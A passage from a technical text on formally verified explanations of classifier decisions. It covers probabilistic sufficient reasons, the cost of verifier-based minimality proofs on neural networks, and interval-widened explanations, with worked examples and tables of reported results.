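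## Guarantees that hold for most inputs

Constraints and distance limits shorten explanations by excluding some inputs from the guarantee altogether. A probabilistic guarantee keeps those inputs but tolerates some exceptions among them. Let D be a probability distribution over the feature space, and δ a threshold between 0 and 1. A set S of features is a δ-sufficient reason for the decision on v if, for an input z drawn from D,

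Pr(N(z) = N(v), given that zᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) ≥ δ.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, defined such sets for yes/no features, with all inputs equally likely (the uniform distribution). They called them "δ-relevant"; later papers also call them probabilistic abductive explanations. In their setting, a set with δ = 1 is an ordinary sufficient reason. Anchors estimates the same probability by sampling.

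For the instance (1, 1, 3) of the example network, the areas and volumes that belong to each class give the exact probabilities under uniform inputs:

| Features fixed | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 41/45, or 91.1% |
| x1 = 1 | 27/32, or 84.4% |
| x2 = 1 | 59/60, or 98.3% |
| x3 = 3 | 767/768, or 99.9% |
| any two | 100% |

The smallest reason has two features at δ = 1, one at δ = 0.95 and none at δ = 0.9. The empty reason qualifies at δ = 0.9 only because class 1 fills 91% of the feature space, so it would be an equally valid reason for every other class 1 decision.

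Lowering δ can never make the smallest reason larger. If S keeps the decision with probability at least δ, it also meets any lower threshold, so the smallest reason for δ still qualifies.

As with a smaller guarantee domain, a weaker guarantee can still lead an algorithm to return a longer explanation. Suppose a bank puts applicants into 20 equally likely credit bands. It rejects everyone in band 1, accepts everyone in band 20, and accepts the rest only if they have both a job and a guarantor. One applicant in band 20 has both. At δ = 1, the deletion algorithm first tries to drop the band but can't, because of band 1. It then drops the other two features and returns {band}. At δ = 0.95 it can drop the band, because a job and a guarantor are enough in 19 of the 20 bands. It must then keep both of them, so it returns two features instead of one.

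### Why fixing another feature can weaken a reason

In the table above, fixing x1 lowers the probability of class 1 from 91.1% to 84.4%, because x1 is fixed at 1, a low value, and low values of x1 favour class 2. Fixing another feature cannot weaken an exact guarantee, but it can lower a probability if it removes a larger share of the inputs that keep the decision than of those that change it.

The smallest example is the function "not x1, or x2" with yes/no features, which outputs 1 for every input except (1, 0). For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 with probability 3/4 when no features are fixed. Fixing x1 = 1 lowers this probability to 1/2, and fixing x2 = 1 raises it to 1.

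Suppose δ = 0.7 and the deletion algorithm tries to drop x2 first. It keeps x2, because x1 alone gives only 1/2. It then drops x1 and returns {x2}. But the empty set is also enough, so x2, which the algorithm could not drop at first, can be dropped once x1 is gone.

Going through the features repeatedly solves the problem here, but not in general. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a tree with three yes/no features that outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), fixing all three features gives probability 1. Fixing any one or two gives 1/2, and fixing none gives 5/8. At δ = 5/8 the deletion algorithm cannot drop any feature, so it returns all three when none is needed. To certify that a reason is irreducible, an algorithm has to rule out every smaller subset of it, not just those with one feature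 fewer.

The problem does not arise for monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. With yes/no features and a positive decision, fixing a feature at 0 never raises the probability of that decision, so those features are always safe to drop. Fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability, so deleting the remaining features one at a time is a reliable test again. Arenas and colleagues prove that deletion then finds an irreducible δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time, provided that the probabilities are easy to compute.

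### The cost of counting exceptions

Finding a smallest exact reason requires searching over sets of features and searching for a counterexample. For a probabilistic reason, counting replaces the second search. The complexity class PP contains questions such as whether more than half of all possible inputs make a circuit output 1. NP^PP contains problems solvable by guessing a candidate and then asking an oracle a question of this kind. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any fixed δ at least 1/2 and below 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for Boolean circuits. ReLU networks can imitate such circuits, so the problem is at least as hard for them. NP^PP contains Σ2p, the class of the exact problem, so tolerating exceptions makes the worst case no easier and probably harder.

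Much of the difficulty comes from cases where the true probability is almost exactly δ. If a small error is acceptable, sampling can replace counting. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the probability for one given set to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. This number does not depend on how many features or neurons the network has, so checking a probabilistic reason is feasible on networks far too large for a verifier. An algorithm that tests 784 sets, one per pixel of an MNIST image, needs about 60,000 samples per set to have 99% confidence that all the estimates are this accurate.

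Sampling does not help find a short reason. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason at most d^(1−α) times the size of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above zero. This holds even if the algorithm is allowed to misjudge probabilities slightly. Returning all d features already gives a reason at most d times the size of the smallest, so hardly any useful guarantee is possible in polynomial time.

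For a decision tree, an algorithm can efficiently compute the probability that the decision stays the same when a given set of features is fixed, by summing over the tree's branches. But Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard for every fixed δ. Finding an irreducible one is also NP-hard when δ is part of the input, although the exact version (δ = 1) takes polynomial time. They left open whether the irreducible version is still hard when δ is fixed in advance at, say, 0.95.

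Linear models are more tractable. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, sort yes/no features by how much each one supports the decision, and prove that under uniform inputs no set of k features gives a higher probability than the top k. Their algorithm then finds the right k by sampling. It picks a threshold at random from a narrow interval around δ to avoid thresholds too close to a true probability. They argue that a bank customer would not care whether an explanation holds for 95% of applicants or 94.9997%. A lender worried about overstating its guarantee can aim slightly above the promised δ.

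### Averaging over all decisions

Bassan and colleagues put these problems in a common form in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Each explanation task becomes a search for a small set S whose value v(S) is at least δ, and its difficulty depends on how v behaves as S grows. For a single decision, v(S) is the probability defined above. They compare it with a "global" value, which averages that probability over all inputs and so equals the chance that two random inputs that agree on S get the same class.

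For "not x1, or x2" with uniform inputs, the two values are:

| Features fixed | Decision on (1, 1) | Average over all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| x1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x1 makes the output less certain when x1 is 1 but determines it when x1 is 0, and certainty rises on average. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding features to S never lowers the global value, for any classifier and any distribution. Checking the removal of each feature on its own is therefore enough to certify that a global reason is irreducible.

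For decision trees with independent features, an irreducible global reason can be found in polynomial time. The same holds for neural networks and tree ensembles if the distribution is a finite dataset with each row equally likely. Finding an irreducible reason for a single decision is NP-hard in both settings. If the features are also independent, then for a fixed dataset a greedy algorithm finds a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. Any such guarantee has been ruled out for single decisions.

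These are the most favourable results for neural networks in this area, but they concern global reasons rather than explanations of individual decisions. In the table, {x1} is a valid global reason at δ = 3/4, although for someone whose input is (1, 1) it leaves the outcome at even odds. A rejected applicant wants an explanation of one rejection, and finding such explanations remains the hard problem. Using a dataset as the distribution also makes some reasons trivial. If every patient has a different cholesterol value, fixing cholesterol leaves only one row, so {cholesterol} counts as a perfect reason whether or not the network uses it.

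### How much shorter the reasons become

In theory, there is no limit to how much smaller a reason can be if it only has to hold for most inputs. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features that outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and the others have weight 1. When all features are 1, every irreducible exact reason contains the first feature and 250 of the others. Fixing the first feature alone makes the output 1 with probability at least 0.999999, because about 500 of the other 999 features will be 1 in a random input and only 250 need to be.

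Measured reductions in length are smaller and uneven. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) computed reasons for three kinds of classifier, assuming uniformly distributed inputs. The table gives average lengths for some of their datasets. The lengths for decision trees and decision diagrams are those of the smallest reasons. The lengths for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, come from an algorithm that shortened only exact reasons with more than seven features.

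| Classifier | Dataset | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Decision tree | kr-vs-kp | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Decision tree | adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Decision tree | letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Decision tree | soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Naive Bayes | mushroom | 10.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Naive Bayes | agaricus | 10.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Naive Bayes | adult | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
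| Decision diagram | lending | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Decision diagram | tic-tac-toe | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Decision diagram | xd6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

When up to 5% of inputs could be exceptions (δ = 0.95), the reasons for spambase, a collection of emails with 57 features, were half as long as the exact ones. The average reduction across all seven decision-tree datasets was 0.9 features, and spambase accounted for more than half of the total. Reasons for the two mushroom datasets also halved in length, from more features than most people could keep in mind to a number that most could. Reasons for soybean were no shorter than the exact ones.

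The loss of monotonicity mattered little in these experiments. Izza and colleagues also ran the simple deletion algorithm on the trees and diagrams. On every dataset, at least 94% of its results were irreducible, and on average they were at most 0.2 features longer than the smallest reasons. On trees, the algorithm took at most 0.01 seconds, while finding a smallest reason took up to 18 seconds. The worst-case theorems are therefore of little use for predicting how these particular classifiers behave.

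Izza and colleagues also used exact counting to check the precision of Anchors. They ran it on the seven tree datasets with a target precision of 95% and uniformly sampled data. Its average true precision reached 95% on only one dataset. On the texture dataset, it was 31.6%, and the explanations averaged 17.5 features, whereas the smallest 0.95-sufficient reasons averaged 5.4.

None of these reductions were measured on neural networks, and they don't transfer directly. The algorithms count inputs exactly, which is easy for a tree but intractable in general for a network. Sampling could replace the counting, but sampling uniformly would fill the free pixels of an image with static. If a network labeled 95% of all static as "8", the empty set would be a 0.95-sufficient reason for every image it labels "8". Judging by EXP-CAM's noise-tested masks, very short explanations of images are probably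 achievable under this distribution, but they would mainly describe how the network classifies static.

### Who the exceptions are

The exceptions to a reason that holds with 95% probability can all fall in one group. Suppose a lender accepts everyone who has a job, except residents of one district, who make up 4% of applicants whatever their other features. For an accepted applicant from elsewhere, {job} is a 0.95-sufficient reason, but an exact reason would have to include the district. In general, a value that occurs in fewer than 5% of inputs can reverse the decision every time and still be missing from the explanation. The explanation can therefore omit the information an auditor needs to find discrimination against a small minority. A probabilistic guarantee also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can deliberately choose inputs that are exceptions.

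The figure also depends on the assumed distribution. In the linear model with 1,000 features, suppose each feature is independently 1 for only 20% of real applicants. About 200 of the 999 smaller features will be 1, but the decision needs 250. The probability that the first feature is enough falls from above 0.999999 to below one in 10,000, even though the model and the explanation are the same. The exact reason with 251 features still holds.

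But a reader learns very little from that exact reason. Any 250 of the 999 smaller features would have worked equally well, so it doesn't matter which ones are listed. The decision holds because the first feature is 1 and enough of the others are too. The one-feature reason includes only the first of these conditions, which is reasonable if inputs with fewer than 250 of the smaller features set to 1 are rare. The case for probabilistic reasons is strong when an exact reason is long because of many unrelated, improbable combinations, but weak when one identifiable group accounts for the exceptions.

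A reader can tell these situations apart only if the explanation includes the distribution and some description of the exceptions. For (1, 1, 3), "x3 = 3 gives class 1 for 99.9% of uniformly distributed inputs" is much more informative if the explanation adds that every exception has x1 below 1/6 and x2 above 3.75. Such a complete description may be infeasible for larger networks, but a verifier that disproves the exact guarantee already returns a counterexample, which the explanation can include without extra computation.

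## What a proof of minimality costs on larger networks

An exact guarantee requires a proof, which sampling can't provide. The deletion algorithm sends the verifier one query per feature, so an MNIST image takes 784 queries. The time for each query can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Dropping a feature requires a proof that no input in the enlarged region gets another class, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a feature has to stay. The proof for the final set also covers the larger sets before it, so one proof and k counterexamples are complete evidence that a reason with k features is irreducible. For the instance (1, 1, 3) of the example network and the reason {x1, x3}, the proof shows that the score is always 5 with x1 and x3 fixed. The counterexample (0, 4, 3) shows that x1 has to stay, and (1, 4, 0) shows the same for x3.

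### When the verifier gives no answer

Practical verifiers stop after a time limit, sometimes with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The algorithm then has to keep the feature, because dropping it without a proof would break the guarantee. The result is still a sufficient reason, but some of its features may be unnecessary.

An incomplete verifier can also leave unnecessary features in an explanation, even without a time limit. Suppose a network has one feature x between −1 and 1 and predicts class 1 if ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1.5. The sum is never more than 1, but interval arithmetic only gives an upper bound of 2, so a verifier that relies on it can't prove that x is safe to drop. The explanation becomes {x} instead of the empty set, although no value of x changes the class.

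Wu and colleagues measured this effect with VeriX, their program for explaining image classifiers. VeriX runs the deletion algorithm and lets each free pixel change by up to ε. They ran it once with a complete verifier, limited to 300 seconds per query, and once with DeepPoly, a fast method that computes bounds but never splits a problem into cases. On MNIST, with ε at 5% of the brightness scale, DeepPoly cut the time per image from 175 to 106 seconds, but the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, ε was only 0.5% and the bounds usually settled the query without splitting. DeepPoly saved no time there, and the average explanation grew from 357 to 385 pixels.

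Boumazouza and colleagues describe minimality as relative to the verifier. A set of features is minimal in this sense if the verifier can't prove that any one of them is safe to drop. A stronger verifier might prove that one is, and so might the same verifier with a longer time limit or a faster computer. Two people can therefore run the same program on the same image and get explanations of different lengths.

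### Traversal order and binary search

VeriX tries to drop unimportant pixels first. It changes each pixel on its own, records how much the network's confidence changes, and sorts the pixels from least to most sensitive. It sets the pixel to zero for traffic signs but inverts its brightness for MNIST, because most background pixels there are already zero. Explanations of MNIST digits averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. On traffic signs the averages were closer, at 357 and 384.

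Many of the pixels that remain are dark background, which the explanation has to include where another digit would have a stroke. VeriX returns counterexamples along with the explanation that show this. For one handwritten "1", changing some of these background pixels together with the free ones produces an "8", and changing others produces a "5" or a "2".

VeriX+, a successor from 2024, uses bounds to choose the order. For each pixel, it computes how low the score of the predicted class could fall if only that pixel changed. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, keeping the algorithm and verifier the same. Explanations averaged 737 features with VeriX's order, 357 with VeriX+'s and 352 with the team's own, which uses the predicted class's lead over its closest rival instead of its score alone. Boumazouza and colleagues object that the approach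 is circular, because a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

VeriX+ also tests features in batches. It checks whether half of the remaining features can safely vary at the same time. If the verifier proves that they can, one query replaces hundreds. If not, VeriX+ splits the batch in two and repeats. When only one of 1,024 features has to stay fixed, this takes about 20 queries instead of 1,024. With a complete verifier, the result is the same as from testing the features one at a time in the same order.

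Testing features in batches wastes queries when many features have to stay, because most queries fail and the algorithm ends up testing single features anyway. De Palma and colleagues found that binary search cut the time per MNIST digit from 183 to 65 seconds on a network with 20 ReLUs. But on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, where more than half of the pixels stayed in the explanation, binary search raised the time from 7,980 to 9,165 seconds.

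### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to save time is to make each query easier. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging neurons that behave similarly on the region being checked. For each class, the merged network returns a range that contains the original network's score. If the lowest score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, the features are sufficient for the merged network and therefore for the original one.

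If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient. The program takes a counterexample from the merged network and runs it through the original. If the original also changes its class, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the counterexample came only from the merging, and the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three features, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons. The network predicts class 2 for the input (0, 1, 1). The example simplifies the merging step, which in the real method also has to account for approximation errors.

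| Network | Features fixed | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | second and third | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proof |
| All three neurons merged | second and third | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proof |
| All three neurons merged | third | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| Two neurons merged | third | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proof |

The coarsest network is enough to drop the first feature. Dropping the second as well requires a slightly larger network, which is still smaller than the original.

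With enough time, the method produces the same explanation as the deletion algorithm run on the original network. It took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 photographs and 56% less on traffic signs. Explaining the decision for one traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average.

The benefit is easier to see under a time limit. After 100 seconds, explanations of MNIST digits averaged 204 pixels with the merged networks and 409 without them. Both methods would have reached the same explanation given enough time, so the extra 205 pixels were ones the slower method had not yet removed.

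Bassan and colleagues also tried reducing the network to a single fixed size, without refinement. With the same 100-second limit, keeping 10% of the neurons gave explanations of 507 pixels, keeping 50% gave 286, and keeping 90% gave 373. Verification on the smallest network was quick but could prove little, while on the largest it could prove more but ran out of time.

### Freeing many features with one bound

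Testing all the features at once, each in its own query on its own processor, would be faster still, but proving that each feature is safe to free on its own doesn't prove that several are safe to free together. For the instance (1, 1, 3) of the example network, freeing any one of the three features is safe, but freeing any two can change the class.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, gets around this by using the bounds inside the verifier as well as its yes-or-no answer. For each rival class i, a method called CROWN computes a linear function of the input that is never smaller than the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the instance, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that it can rise when feature j varies. For a set A of features, FAME computes what Boumazouza and colleagues call a batch certificate:

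Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over the features j in A)

If Φ(A) is zero or less, no other class can score higher than the predicted class, so all the features in A can be freed together without changing the prediction. The rises for individual features can be summed because the bound is linear, even though the network is not.

In a small example from Boumazouza and colleagues, b is −10 for the first rival and −20 for the second, so the total rise must not exceed 10 for the first or 20 for the second.

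| Feature | Rise for rival 1 (budget 10) | Rise for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| second | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| third | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees the third feature, which has the smallest share. Freeing the first feature as well brings the totals to 5 and 11. Φ is then the larger of −10 + 5 and −20 + 11, which is −5, so both features are safe to free. Freeing the second feature too would bring the totals to 12 and 15 and Φ to 2, so that feature stays. This does not prove that the decision depends on it, because the linear bound may overestimate what the rival can reach.

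Finding the largest batch that fits all the budgets is NP-hard when there are several rivals. On average, the greedy rule came within about nine features of the largest batch, and it was 9 to 13 times as fast as an exact solver.

The bounds are often too loose to be useful when every feature can vary. FAME therefore first computes them under the assumption that at most m features change, and frees no more than m. This is safe because the others stay fixed. It tries different values of m, frees the largest batch it finds, recomputes the bounds and repeats. It then tests the remaining features individually with the same bounds. An optional last stage runs VeriX+ with a complete verifier on the features that are still left.

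Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on four small networks, two fully connected (FC) and two convolutional (CNN). The table gives the average number of features kept and the average time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
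| GTSRB-FC | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

On GTSRB-CNN, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find sets of 322 features, but didn't prove that they were minimal. VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find irreducible sets, from which no feature could be dropped, and these had 338 features. An irreducible set isn't always the smallest possible, because its size depends on the order in which features are removed, and here a different order led to smaller sets.

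The final stage with the complete verifier shortened the explanations only slightly. On GTSRB-CNN it removed no features and raised the total time from 7 to 138 seconds. Quick searches for adversarial examples had already shown that many features had to stay, but they left about 220 candidates for the verifier to check. On MNIST-CNN the final stage removed between eight and nine pixels.

FAME doesn't always give shorter explanations than VeriX+. On GTSRB-FC its sets were 6% larger, though it found them ten times as fast. The sets for this network averaged 243 features after a single round of freeing but 333 after repeated rounds, even though later rounds should only free more features and make the sets smaller. Boumazouza and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

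They also ran FAME on a deeper network, a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, on which VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. For the complete procedure they report only 241 freed pixels, which is hard to reconcile with 476 because the last step can't fix a pixel that has already been freed. By either count, more than half of the image remained in the explanation, and nobody knows how much of that would remain in an irreducible one.

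### Features the verifier cannot decide

On the largest networks, counterexamples are as hard to find as proofs. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier systems could compute provably irreducible explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues tested a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, trained in a way that made it unusually easy to verify, and allowed 60 seconds per query. Explanations of three MNIST digits averaged 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours each. Explanations of three CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 731 features and took about seven hours each.

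The verifier found no counterexamples in all that time. Every feature in these explanations was kept because the verifier had failed to reach an answer, so there was no evidence that any of them was necessary for the guarantee.

The usual treatment of undecided features contributes to the problem. The deletion algorithm fixes an undecided feature for the rest of the run, which keeps the region small. Small regions make proofs easier, but large ones make counterexamples easier to find. De Palma and colleagues' program, FaVeX, can let undecided features continue to vary in later queries. It then sorts the features into three groups:

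- The invariants are features for which the verifier proves that the class stays the same when all of them vary together.
- The unknowns are features on which the verifier reached no answer.
- The counterfactuals are features for which the verifier found a counterexample when they varied together with the invariants and the unknowns.

The explanation consists of the unknowns and the counterfactuals. Fixing all of them guarantees the decision.

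De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features from a breast-cancer dataset. In a standard run, the verifier proves that x1 to x5 and x8 are safe to free, finds a counterexample for x6, and times out on x7 and x9. The explanation is {x6, x7, x9}, with a counterexample for only one of its features. If x7 continues to vary after its timeout, the verifier also finds counterexamples for x8 and x9. The explanation is then {x6, x7, x8, x9}, and only x7 lacks a counterexample.

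This example also shows that a counterfactual feature is not always a necessary part of the explanation. The first run proved that {x6, x7, x9} is sufficient, so the second explanation doesn't need x8. The counterexample for x8 works only if x7 changes as well, but the explanation fixes x7. The second explanation also breaks a condition in De Palma and colleagues' definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove that any single feature of the explanation is safe to free.

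The counterexamples would be more informative if the verifier could also determine whether the counterfactuals are sufficient by themselves. If they are, they form an irreducible reason, because each already has a counterexample. If they are not, the guarantee also requires at least one of the unknowns.

The next table compares the two treatments of undecided features. Its figures are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

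| ReLUs and images | Standard: features kept | Standard: seconds | FaVeX: counterfactuals | FaVeX: unknowns | FaVeX: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, MNIST | 247.8 | 2,690 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
| 25,000, CIFAR-10 | 461.0 | 8,984 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 |
| 230,000, MNIST | 452.0 | 14,318 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | 730.7 | 25,487 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 |

Letting the unknowns vary made the computation three to eight times as fast, but the explanations were up to 3% longer. The user does learn which features in the explanation have a counterexample and which don't. For the MNIST digits on the larger network, the counterfactual features, about 207 pixels, might form an irreducible reason on their own, or many of the 249 unknowns might also have to stay in the explanation.

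FaVeX also saves time by reusing work between consecutive queries, which usually differ by only one free feature. It reuses the case splits from the previous proof. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous search and varies only the new feature. It uses binary search until a query about a single feature fails, then tests the rest one at a time.

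On a network with 100 ReLUs, these changes cut the time per CIFAR-10 photograph to 14 seconds, from 198 with binary search, and the explanations still averaged 204 features. Reusing case splits and narrowing the search for counterexamples each accounted for just under half of the gain. On the networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, reusing case splits did not clearly help. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation still takes on the order of an hour on such networks, which are small by the standards of practical applications.

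### Networks designed to be cheap to explain

The cost also depends on the network's design. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Here β is a constant, and the model predicts class 1 if the score is zero or more. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) showed how to find a smallest sufficient reason for such a model without an exponential search.

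Their method resembles the one that Fernandes and Rocha use for linear models. If the model predicts class 1, varying each feature can lower the score by up to a certain amount. These maximum drops add up because no component depends on more than one feature, so the smallest reason fixes the features with the largest drops.

The exact drop of a neural component can be hard to compute, but bounds are enough to sort the features. If one drop lies between 3.8 and 4.3 and another between 2.7 and 3.2, the first is larger. The verifier narrows the bounds for all components in parallel until the ranges no longer overlap. A binary search through the sorted features then takes about log n queries on the whole model to find how many to fix.

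Sorting takes more queries if two drops are nearly equal. Even in the worst case, the total number of queries grows only linearly with the amount of data needed to write the model down, rather than with the number of features.

Bassan and colleagues compared the method with the deletion algorithm, which they ran with a sensitivity-based order.

| Dataset | Smallest reason | Deletion algorithm |
|---|---|---|
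| Breast cancer | 4.0 features in 36 s | 16.3 features in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features in 133 s | 3.8 features in 408 s |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features in 318 s | 9.5 features in 250 s |

On the credit data, a good order was enough to produce explanations within a tenth of a feature of the smallest size. On HELOC, the new method was slower than the deletion algorithm. Replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to a few seconds on the credit and HELOC data, but the verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations, respectively.

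Additive models are restrictive, however. The effect of a person's income on the score, for example, can't depend on their debt. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models whose components can each take several features. They proved that for some fixed number k, finding a smallest reason is Σ2p-hard even if no component takes more than k features. The problem is then as hard for these models as it is for unrestricted networks.

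Two components can now share a feature, so adding their separate drops no longer always gives the total drop. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features. One component depends on x1 and x2, and the other on x2 and x3. With x1 and x3 fixed at 1, the components give −2 and 3 if x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 if x2 is 1. The score is 1 in both cases, so {x1, x3} is sufficient. Adding each component's worst case gives −4, which would require x2 to be 0 and 1 at the same time.

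One solution is to accept this pessimistic sum. Any set that passes the stricter test is sufficient, and finding the smallest set that passes takes only linearly many calls to a verifier and an integer-programming solver. But a smaller set may be sufficient and still fail the test. Refaeli and colleagues' method gave shorter explanations than both versions of the deletion algorithm on only four of nine datasets, though it was faster on eight.

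The other solution is to restrict which features may interact. If the interacting features form separate groups of at most s features, the program can treat each group as a single component, and the drops of different groups add up exactly. For a fixed s, finding a smallest reason again takes a linear number of calls. The explanations were shorter than those of the deletion algorithm on all nine datasets. On a German credit dataset, they contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% for the better of the two deletion runs, and took 216 seconds instead of 1,620.

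The amount of computation rises quickly with group size, because the program needs bounds for every subset of each group, and a group of s features has 2ˢ subsets. On a bike-rental dataset, allowing four features per component instead of two raised the model's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but it also raised the maximum group size from four features to six. The method solved every instance with two or three features per component but had far more difficulty with four.

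## Boxes: explanations that give ranges of values

The share of the feature space that a cube covers is the product of the fractions of feature values that its conditions allow. With yes/no features, every fraction is 1/2, so the shortest explanation is also the most general. With other features, the fractions differ, and two wide conditions can cover more of the space than a single narrow one. A condition that fixes a continuous feature at one value allows a fraction of zero, so any explanation containing it has zero volume, however short it is. For example, a guarantee for patients whose cholesterol is exactly 236 covers hardly any patients besides the one being explained.

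Replacing single values with ranges makes an explanation cover a nonzero volume of the input space. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) similarly argues that, when features have more than two values, more general and more informative reasons can replace the ordinary ones.

### Widening a reason into a box

An interval explanation is a set of conditions of the form l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u that together guarantee the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, define a closely related notion that starts from an irreducible sufficient reason S for the instance v. An inflated explanation assigns to each feature j in S a set Eⱼ of values that includes vⱼ, such that

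for every x in the feature space: if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for every j in S, then N(x) = N(v),

and no Eⱼ can take in further values while the other sets stay as they are. The features outside S remain completely free. Eⱼ can be a range or a list of categories.

The algorithm widens one feature at a time:

1. Compute an irreducible reason and let each Eⱼ contain only the instance's own value.
2. Take the next feature in the chosen order. If it is categorical, try adding each of its other values in turn, and keep a value if the verifier proves the decision constant on the enlarged box.
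3. If the feature is numerical, ask whether its range can extend all the way to the maximum. If not, raise the upper end in small steps until a proof fails, and go back one step. Then do the same downwards.
4. Keep the resulting set and move on to the next feature.

Binary search can replace the small steps when the feature has finite bounds. Every accepted set comes with a proof for the whole box, so the explanation is still valid if the search stops early.

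Izza and colleagues give the example of a classifier that grades students using four marks out of 10. The final score is the higher of two numbers: the mark for an optional research project, and 0.3·quiz + 0.6·exam + 0.1·homework. A score from 7 up to but not including 9 is a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and the irreducible reason is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". With steps of 0.2, the algorithm widens this to a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. The ranges show that the project mark is high enough to secure at least a B and the quiz mark is low enough to prevent an A. The original reason doesn't show this, since "quiz = 5" could equally mean that the quiz mark was high enough. The steps make the ranges slightly narrower than necessary, because any quiz mark below 6.67 and any project mark from 7 up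 to but not including 9 would still guarantee a B.

In another example, a classifier decides whether drivers are an accident risk from their age group and the colour of their car. The reason for one young driver's rating covers one of the 18 possible combinations. The inflated explanation, "young or senior, and a red, blue, green or black car", covers all eight combinations that the classifier rates as a risk.

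Izza and colleagues tested the algorithm on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. It added values to the reasons on all but three. Those three contain only yes/no features, so widening a condition would mean dropping it, which irreducibility rules out. The average time per explanation was 7 seconds. It was 0.4 seconds on the adult dataset, compared with 0.2 for the plain reason, and 144 seconds on a breast-cancer dataset with 33 features, compared with 0.8. Trees make the task easier because they compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so the algorithm only has to try the intervals between them. Neural networks have no such list. Izza and colleagues measured how many values the algorithm added, but not how much coverage the explanation gained.

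### The order of widening

The reason {x1, x3} for (1, 1, 3) in the example network leaves x2 free. The network predicts class 1 when 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2. Since 4·x2 is at most 16, the prediction is class 1 for every x2 exactly when 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 16. At (1, 1, 3) the left side is 6 + 15 = 21, which leaves a slack of 5.

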